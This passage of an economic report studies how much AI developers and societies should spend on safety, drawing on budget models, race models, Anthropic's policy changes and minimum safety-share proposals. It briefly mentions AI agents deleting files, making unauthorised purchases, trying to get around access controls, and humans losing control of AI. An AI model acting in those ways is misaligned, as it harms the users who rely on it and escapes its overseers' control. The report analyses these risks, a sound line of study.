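As the cost of halving the chance rises, the best budget first rises and then falls. If safety work is very effective, a small budget removes nearly all the danger. The best budget peaks at $368 million, when each halving costs about $255 million, and falls to zero when a halving costs $693 million. A low budget could therefore be right either because safety work is very effective or because it hardly works.

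Effectiveness matters most, because it also determines how much danger remains. At the best budget, the remaining expected loss is 1/k, or $144 million in the example. This amount doesn't depend on the initial chance or size of the loss, so only more effective safety work reduces it.

Underestimating the risk costs the company more than overestimating it. If the company budgets for a 1% chance and the true chance is 10%, it spends too little, and its total cost is $966 million higher than necessary. If the true chance is 0.1%, it should have spent nothing, but the mistake costs only $194 million. A company that is equally unsure in both directions should therefore lean towards spending more.

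The shape of the curve is also a guess. In the testing example, the expected failure rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of clean rounds, so each halving took twice as many rounds as the last. If all safety work followed that pattern and the first $100 million halved the chance, the best budget for a $100 billion loss would be $216 million, not far from the $279 million under the earlier curve. But for a $10 trillion loss, the best budget would be $3.1 billion, compared with $944 million under the earlier curve.

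### Charles Jones's estimate for a whole country

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

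His back-of-the-envelope calculation multiplies three numbers. If s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 180 is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000. The 1% is the chance of extinction over the next two decades. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level, so a risk of 1% would become 0.9999%. Jones assumed this value rather than measuring it, and considers it cautious. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), marks it with two question marks.

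The full model uses the same exponential curve as the simple one, except that part of the risk remains no matter how much is spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones leaves out the welfare of future generations in this case, and the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

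| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Twenty years until the danger instead of ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

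As in the simple model, the best budget is highest when spending is moderately effective. It is lower when spending works either better or worse than in the baseline.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. People sometimes summarise the paper as recommending 1 to 15% of income. The low end is the share Jones considers justified in most scenarios, and the high end is roughly his baseline result.

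To judge whether such sums are realistic, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Most of that cost was lost output, so his "spending" could include the income a country gives up by developing AI more slowly.

### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with another number in the same working paper. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. By his valuation, the country would be paying about four times what the reduction is worth.

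The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The March 2025 version uses ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year's spending when comparing the cost with the value of life. If the cost covers all ten years, k p₀ L is about 0.42 in the baseline, which is below 1, so the best budget is zero. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in his last variation, would raise it to between 2 and 3% of GDP per year. Correcting the cost would also lower the simulation average and raise the proportion of runs in which the best budget is zero.

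This doesn't change Jones's estimate of what safety is worth. A population that values its lives at the official rate should be willing to give up about 12% of GDP per year for ten years to eliminate a 1% extinction risk. Whether a real programme deserves that much money depends on how far it reduces the risk. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk costs a year's GDP, or about $31 trillion. If it cost $100 million, as in the first example, the best budget would be about $1.7 billion in total, less than 0.01% of one year's GDP, and it would eliminate nearly all of the removable risk.

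Growiec and Prettner (2025) put an even higher value on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they calculate that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption every year. This too is the most that people should be willing to pay for complete success, and it doesn't measure what a programme that might fail is worth.

### Do people value survival that highly?

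Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments would spend nearly this much. Jones adds up the values of individual lives, and people may not think about extinction that way. Chevalier looks at what the United States has spent on the comparable danger of an asteroid strike.

Chevalier roughly estimates that the chance of an asteroid destroying the country or a large part of it was 2.4 in a million per year, or 24 in a million over ten years. A programme to find and deflect asteroids may have halved that ten-year risk for about $3 billion. In a population of 340 million, this would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. Jones's model values a life ten years from now at about $7.5 million, so the country spent as if a life were worth a tenth of that. Chevalier stresses that this calculation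 is very rough, and the low spending could also mean that the public has trouble judging tiny probabilities. A 2023 survey found that only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

Lashkari also points out that researchers' estimates of extinction risk come from surveys, and that the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents may push the estimates up. He suggests that decision-makers who can't settle on one probability might plan for the highest plausible one. That would usually justify more spending, so long as the spending reduces the risk.

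### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Jones's paper attracted attention on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good with limited money. A post there by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

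The $100 million figure now looks far too low for current spending. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic's safety compute would cost about $700 million per year, not counting salaries or any other company's spending. One percent of US GDP would still be more than 400 times that $700 million.

A commenter objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, so the same money would do far more good there. The poster replied that Jones was writing for governments, which already use the $10 million figure in their decisions. The $10 million is also what a life is worth to the people at risk, not what it costs to save one, so the $5,000 should be compared with the cost of saving a life through AI safety work.

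Under Jones's assumptions, his baseline programme would cost about $49 trillion and save about 1.1 million American lives on average, or more than $40 million per life. If $100 million halved the removable risk, saving a life would cost about $1,000, less than the charities need. Whether the commenter is right therefore depends on how effective the spending is. Counting people in other countries would make both costs per life much lower.

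An extension of the model, later posted to the forum, drops the assumption that people are selfish. People in this version divide their income between their own consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. Aid budgets show roughly how much they will give up to save strangers. Reducing extinction risk also protects strangers, so to be consistent they should be willing to pay for that too. This raises the back-of-the-envelope estimate from 1.8% to about 4% of GDP. The argument for valuing safety more highly is reasonable, but the 4% still depends on the assumed effectiveness of 0.01.

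### A share of GDP is not a share of a company's budget

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion per year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about nine times Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026, and more than any AI company could spend. Jones's figure covers a whole country's effort rather than one company's, including government programmes, university research and whatever the country gives up by moving more slowly on AI. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could help pay for it.

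Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. If the country had spent another 1% of GDP on safety, safety would have made up half of the combined total, and at 8% it would have made up almost 90%. These shares don't show how an individual developer should divide its research compute, and the 1% of GDP figure doesn't mean that 1% of a company's budget is enough.

To use the formula, a company would need its own estimates of the chance that its systems cause the loss, how much its spending reduces that chance, and the size of the loss. It would also have to decide whose losses to include, since a company that counts only the damage it would have to pay for will spend less than society would want.

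### Customers or capability research?

A company that decides to do more safety work needs chips for it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the results.

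The model covers one developer's 18-month "takeoff period", from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI during the period is 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. The compute split is also an assumption, based partly on Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute.

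Danger per month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much safety knowledge the developer has built up:

danger per month = (a + b × speed of progress) × e^(−K)

Here a is the risk of having a model of a given capability in use, b is the risk of making it more capable, and K is safety knowledge. Both risks rise with capability. Slower research exposes people to each level of capability for longer, which adds to the risk from use, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before models reach the most dangerous levels.

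More compute brings diminishing returns in both safety and capability research. Doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning happens without dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Halving the share spent on capabilities delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, partly because the developer keeps adding chips.

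Gan compares the two options by the services that customers lose under each. If the chips come from customers, customers lose services immediately, but capability research stays on schedule. If the chips come from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other uses.

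The answer therefore depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. The table shows how much each option reduces the total danger per unit of lost services.

| Who gives up the chips | Customers can use all the freed chips, giving them 95% of compute | Customers can use none of them and stay at 45% |
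|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers would end up with 63.5% of compute after the takeoff. Gan calls this share the funding threshold. Above it, taking the compute from customers is better, and below it, capability research should contribute too.

Several assumptions can change this threshold a lot. The main case assumes that customers need four times the service to get twice the value. If the value of extra service falls off faster than that, taking chips from customers soon causes large losses, and taking them from capability research may sacrifice less value, however many chips customers can use later. If it falls off more slowly, taking chips from customers can sacrifice less value even when they can't use any of the freed chips. A safety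 programme that takes away more than about 30% of customers' services should also take chips from capability research.

A developer that already gives capability research more than 64% of its compute should take extra safety compute from that research, since cutting a large research programme slightly causes little delay. Gan points out that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

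That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the 73% also covers free users and safety work. Without them, the estimates given earlier put the research share at about 62%, just under the 64% threshold. It could be higher, since the 73% is a minimum, but Gan acknowledges that a share below 64% can't be ruled out.

### Why the safety compute should come early

In these simulations, the timing of safety compute matters more than who gives it up. Gan compared several plans that each reduced services to customers by 11.5%.

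| Plan | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% of compute for safety | 75% | 25% |
| A steady 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| More safety early on, taken from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| More safety early on, with cuts to capability research allowed as well | 50.1% | 13.4% |

The last row assumes customers can't use the freed chips, which favours cutting research. Even then, cutting research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

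In the third plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. The earlier the company gains safety knowledge, the more of the total danger that knowledge can protect against. Using chips for safety research early also takes less away from customers, because the models those chips would otherwise run are weaker and the company has fewer chips in total.

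In earlier economic models, including one Charles Jones published in 2016, societies shift resources towards safety as they grow richer. Gan gets the opposite result partly because the danger in his model ends with the takeoff. If the danger continued afterwards, there would still be reason to start early, but the percentages in the table would no longer hold. In one test with continuing danger, a fixed plan with the same service budget left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

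The percentages depend on risks that Gan assumed for the scenario, so they don't predict what more safety compute would do at a real company. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research to match a judgement that pausing for 12 months at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the pause would reduce it only to 50%, the third plan leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%. If the pause would reduce it to 30%, the plan leaves a 43% chance.

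Gan also tested what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Under the 11.5% budget, the best fixed plan was within 0.15 percentage points of the best plan chosen with full knowledge, as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. When it did, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points, which is another reason to report dual-use compute separately.

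### The return that nobody has measured

Each of these models has to assume how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. The $100 million in the first example is invented. Jones picked one year's GDP and then ran simulations in which the effect ranged from none to almost complete success. Gan worked backwards from a judgement about a pause that nobody has tried. The experiments on training methods described earlier measured improvements on benchmarks, but nobody knows how to use those to estimate the reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

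The simple model gives a rough estimate of a measurement's value. Suppose a company facing a 1% chance of losing $100 billion thinks that halving the chance is equally likely to cost $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. Without knowing which is true, its best budget is about $154 million, and its total expected cost is $568 million. If it could find out first, it would spend $61 million, $279 million or nothing, respectively, and its total expected cost would average $500 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $68 million for an experiment that gave a clear answer.

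Part of that answer could come from the experiment suggested earlier, in which outsiders test copies of a model trained with different safety budgets. It would measure failures common enough to count, such as unauthorised purchases or attempts to get around access controls. Someone would still have to judge whether extra spending that halves those failures also halves the chance of a disaster.

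## Why might a company spend less than society would want?

A company that minimises its own costs counts only the losses it expects to bear itself. The simple model above minimised S + p(S) × L, where L was the whole loss from a disaster. If the company bears only a fraction b of that loss, its best budget becomes

S* = ln(k p₀ b L) / k

In the worked example, the company started with a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, and every $100 million of safety work halved that chance.

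| Share of the loss the company bears | Its best budget | Remaining chance of disaster | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $279 million | 0.14% | $424 million |
| Half | $179 million | 0.29% | $468 million |
| A fifth | $47 million | 0.72% | $768 million |
| A tenth | Zero | 1% | $1 billion |

Each time the company's share halves, its budget falls by $100 million, reaching zero at a share of about 14%. The first halving costs society only $44 million, because the company still does most of the useful validation. Reducing the share from a half to a tenth costs society another $532 million.

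A company may pay for only a small share of the harm it causes. Victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $20 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, its owners lose at most a fifth of the total.

One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. Five companies worth $20 billion each could together cover the $100 billion. The company that caused the disaster would still lose only $20 billion, so its incentive would be no stronger than before. But the other four would lose the remaining $80 billion, which would give them a good reason to inspect its safety work or charge it a higher premium.

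### A race in which precautions cost speed

Competition gives companies another reason to underspend, because a careful company may lose to a less careful one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

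The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally, including those that took every precaution.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

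s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to μ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
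|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Merging teams usually helps, and so does reducing enmity, such as through joint projects. A windfall clause, an advance promise to share extremely large profits, should work similarly because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Funders could also favour research in which skipping precautions gives little advantage.

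A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble on safety, which seems to count against publishing how capable each company's AI systems are. However, this result comes from a model in which teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied two firms that can change speed at any time, and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies watch each other for years, so the second model seems closer to their situation. Neither model covers the disclosure of safety budgets.

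### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Unlike Armstrong's teams, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) have limited resources to split between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

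When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. In an invented example, reaching AGI without a catastrophe is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or minus $20 billion. But a firm that stays out while a rival finishes can expect to lose $90 billion. Joining with an even chance of winning reduces its expected loss to $55 billion, so it joins.

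The effect of limiting compute also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. In an explanation of the paper published by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious government project could also help, as could a firm's credible promise to go slower, because its competitors should then slow down too.

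Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of losses a company doesn't bear, using the same takeoff scenario as his work on compute. With three racing companies, a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Safety compute stays at 5% throughout, so the racing companies fall short by taking too little time.

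If Gan first removes the contest for the commercial prize, more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1% disappears. The contest explains less of the gap if he first makes each company count all the danger it adds, instead of a third of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

This is weak evidence about real companies. Gan set the strength of the contest to make his companies choose to race at the assumed speed, so the contest accounts for whatever the other motives can't. The common rule also isn't necessarily what society would want, because it leaves out benefits to customers and harm to people outside the companies.

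### Reasons to spend more

Even firms that care only about profit may choose not to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low, but racing stops being an equilibrium when it is high, and they slow down without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

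Two tied firms that start level with safety knowledge can either race ahead of it or keep pace with it. Both do better by keeping pace if the effective risk of disaster from racing is greater than the extra profit growth it brings. If profits would grow by 10% per year with racing and 5% with keeping pace, the risk has to exceed about 5% per year. Even then, one firm might gain by breaking away. But a company that becomes convinced its own models are dangerous has a selfish reason to slow down, particularly if its rival is convinced too.

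*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition may make firms rush to deploy, but may also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience.

Then there are the customers. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT produced a model people much preferred, and a business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files. Suppose each dollar of safety work brings back v dollars in sales or avoided repairs. The company's real cost is then 1 − v, and its best budget is

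S* = ln(k p₀ b L / (1 − v)) / k

A company that bears half the loss but recovers 50 cents of every dollar it spends would spend $279 million, the same as if it bore the whole loss and recovered nothing. With the same recovery, a company that bears a tenth of the loss would spend $47 million, whereas without it the company would spend nothing. Incidents also raise b, the share of the loss the company bears. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paid for an investigation and paused training, and California later sued it.

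How much these incentives help depends on the kind of failure. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. So v could be large for everyday reliability and close to zero for the worst harms. It also depends on what the company sells. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that different business strategies may lead users to demand more or less safety.

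Outside pressure can distort the budget in a similar way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose the measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. For example, $10 million might buy either a familiar test that lowers the risk by 2% or an obscure one that lowers it by 10%. A company that mainly wants to reassure a regulator who has heard only of the familiar test will buy that one.

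### What the companies did

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is close to what the race models predict. The company had previously pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge and separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

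The company kept the safeguards it already had, which Anthropic (2026) says it had put in place at reasonable cost, but stopped promising the expensive ones. For example, it turned its promise of much stronger security against theft by governments into a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still commits to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and it can't yet match that case. Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most worrying situation in the race models.

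But the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite but was writing for himself, also says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for this. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and add that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They are fairly positive about the change but think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

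OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay later in the year are harder to explain as part of a simple race. Anthropic acted alone, and Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay probably went beyond what the February policy required.

One explanation, from Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that the summer's incidents convinced both companies that the danger was high. Lawsuits and investigations may also have raised the share of the losses they expected to bear. Or their leaders may care about more than profit. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and they would lead to different behaviour once memories of the incidents fade.

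The delays were also short compared with those in the models. Anthropic's was six weeks, while Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff in a scenario that is only illustrative. Gan also finds that when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

Some people inside the companies seem to agree. Three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web reports that he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them.

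### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Companies that ask for rules may have commercial reasons. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Mozilla estimated in September that cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the leading American ones. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious". Both she and von Thun accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

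Testing costs lend this objection some support. In the earlier budget for one release, the same tests cost 3.7% as much as a large developer's final training run but 74% as much as a small developer's. A rule requiring these tests of both would barely affect the large developer but might put the small one out of business.

Anthropic would address this by exempting small developers. Its policy says that whoever decides which developers must make a case for their safety should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens, and its proposed law would apply only above high thresholds for compute and money. This deals with the small developer in the example but does less about a large foreign competitor that sells cheaply, which is the kind Loke has in mind.

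Bueno de Mesquita makes a more general defence. In his model, a firm can want rules for the whole industry because they relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. A company could therefore sincerely ask for regulation while racing. But in the same model, and in most cases in Armstrong's, fewer competitors also means less danger, so a rule that protected the largest companies might improve safety while raising prices for customers.

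A sincere company and a self-interested one could ask for the same rule, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. Asking how much the rule would burden the company that proposed it is more useful. A limit on the speed of capability research would restrict the leading companies heavily if it applied to them as strictly as to everyone else, but a ban on downloadable models would hardly affect a company that doesn't release any. Von Thun would rather have public authorities set the requirements, as the EU does in its AI Act, than let the companies decide which risks are acceptable.

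## Should developers have to spend a minimum share on safety?

A company that spends money on safety risks falling behind competitors that don't, but a legal minimum would make them all spend. The best-known proposal would have AI developers devote at least a third of their research and development budgets to safety, which is several times what any of them is known to spend. No current law requires any minimum share.

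### Where the one-third figure comes from

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that big technology companies and public research funders should spend "at least one-third" of their AI research and development budgets on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They released the first version a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain (Insurance Journal, 2023), and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

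The money would cover more than safety validation. The list includes understanding what happens inside neural networks and testing for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled influence campaigns. A company could arguably comply by spending most of the money on the last two, without checking whether its own agents stay within their permissions.

Bengio and colleagues call a one-third share for safety comparable to funding for capabilities, although capability work would get twice as much if it received the rest. They don't calculate the figure, but argue that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Both points support spending more on safety, but neither shows why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. In the sentence proposing the share,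 they cite only a 2021 research agenda.

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford in October 2023, proposed the same fraction. Its statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls on leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D". It also calls on governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. This version is stricter because ethical use doesn't count toward the third, but it doesn't explain the fraction either. Six of its 19 signatories, including Bengio, also co-wrote the paper, so the two calls are hardly independent.

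By the rough estimate used earlier, a third of Anthropic's research compute cost about $76 million per week in July 2026, while the company spent $14 million per week on safety. The real gap is probably smaller, because a research budget also includes salaries and the one-third proposal counts more kinds of work as safety than Anthropic did.

### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes minimum shares of compute instead of money. Leading developers would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. They could instead donate the 25% to safety nonprofits. At most 5% would remain for capability research. The main purpose is to slow capability work while the companies keep earning revenue.

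| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Percentage of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One-third | AI research and development budget | Safety and ethical use, including bias and resilience |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | One-third | AI research and development budget | Safety |
| AI Futures Project, at the start | About 5% | All compute | Safety research with published results, or donated compute |
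| AI Futures Project, later | About 25% | All compute | The same |

The 25% is a share of all compute, so it can be a larger requirement than a third of research compute. If 30 of every 100 units of compute are left for research, safety would take 25 of them, or 83%. For a developer that uses half its compute for research, a third of its research compute would be only 17% of all compute.

The AI Futures Project justifies the 5% by arguing that society could tolerate the result even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It gives no similar reason for the 25% and doesn't estimate how much compute safety researchers need. The group put its proposals together in about a week and calls them tentative.

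### The case for a fixed share

A fixed share is easy to understand and to check. A board knows in advance how much it has to set aside, and a journalist can compare the published figure with the minimum without knowing how to evaluate a model. A fixed share is also harder for a government to abuse, because the same percentage applies to every company, whereas a government could pressure a risk assessor to fail a company it dislikes. A bribed inspector who ignores a 10-point shortfall is also easier to catch than one who makes a lenient judgement.

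A minimum also applies to a developer's rivals. Suppose two competing developers each raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third. The share left for capability research falls from 94% to 67%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, both slow down by about 16% and neither gains on the other. If only one company made the change, it would be about 16% slower than its rival.

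A minimum set as a share of each year's budget also grows with the company. OpenAI's 20% pledge, by contrast, covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the company's compute as the company expanded.

Supporters of a minimum also have a good argument against measuring results instead. Nobody yet knows what to measure for the worst failures, but a developer can pay people to invent tests for them.

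### Relabelling, waste and the wrong kind of work

The most obvious way to meet a high minimum is to relabel existing work as safety. Suppose a developer spends 6% of its research compute on safety and another 40% on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for being harmless as well as for finishing its tasks. Counting about two-thirds of that training as safety would raise the developer's share to about a third. Moving capability work onto a contractor's chips, one of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen, would also raise the share, because it shrinks the developer's total compute.

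The AI Futures Project proposes that companies be required, by default, to publish the results and code of everything they count towards the minimum. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the work was public, which is much easier than deciding what it was for.

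A publication requirement might lead researchers to keep a company's best models and production code out of their experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the findings less relevant to the systems people use. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and auditors could approve others. The requirement also suits safety testing badly, because nobody should publish a working method for getting weapon instructions out of a model that is on sale. Unless testing had its own exception, a company could meet the minimum with excellent papers about small models while barely testing its next product.

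Then there is the question of whether safety researchers could use so much compute well. In Gan's model, where safety compute brings diminishing returns, raising the share from 5% to 25% of all compute speeds up learning by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(25/5) = 1.62

That means a share five times as large produces 62% more learning. Gan assumed this relationship rather than measuring it, and cheap AI researchers like those in Anthropic's experiments might find uses for compute that people can't. Raising the share gradually from 5%, and letting companies donate to outside researchers, would also limit the waste. But no one has shown that a company could spend a third of its research budget on safety next year without much of it going to poor projects.

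A single percentage also does not account for differences in risk. Under the one-third rule, a small developer with a $30 million research budget would have to spend $10 million on safety, even if its models were too weak to do much harm. By comparison, the tests in the earlier budget for one release cost $3.7 million. A large developer would have to spend the same fraction on a minor update as on the first model that could break into a power company. Exempting small developers would solve only part of this problem, because a company's risk changes over time.

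The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism of its proposal. Holding capability research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. It would therefore adjust the shares as measured capabilities change. This would make the rule better but more complicated, although Gan found that committing to a constant share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

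### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The alternative is to require a result and let the company find out what it costs. Developers already commit to results voluntarily in their frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Typically, a policy names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. Bengio and colleagues also call for these "if-then" commitments until regulation is ready.

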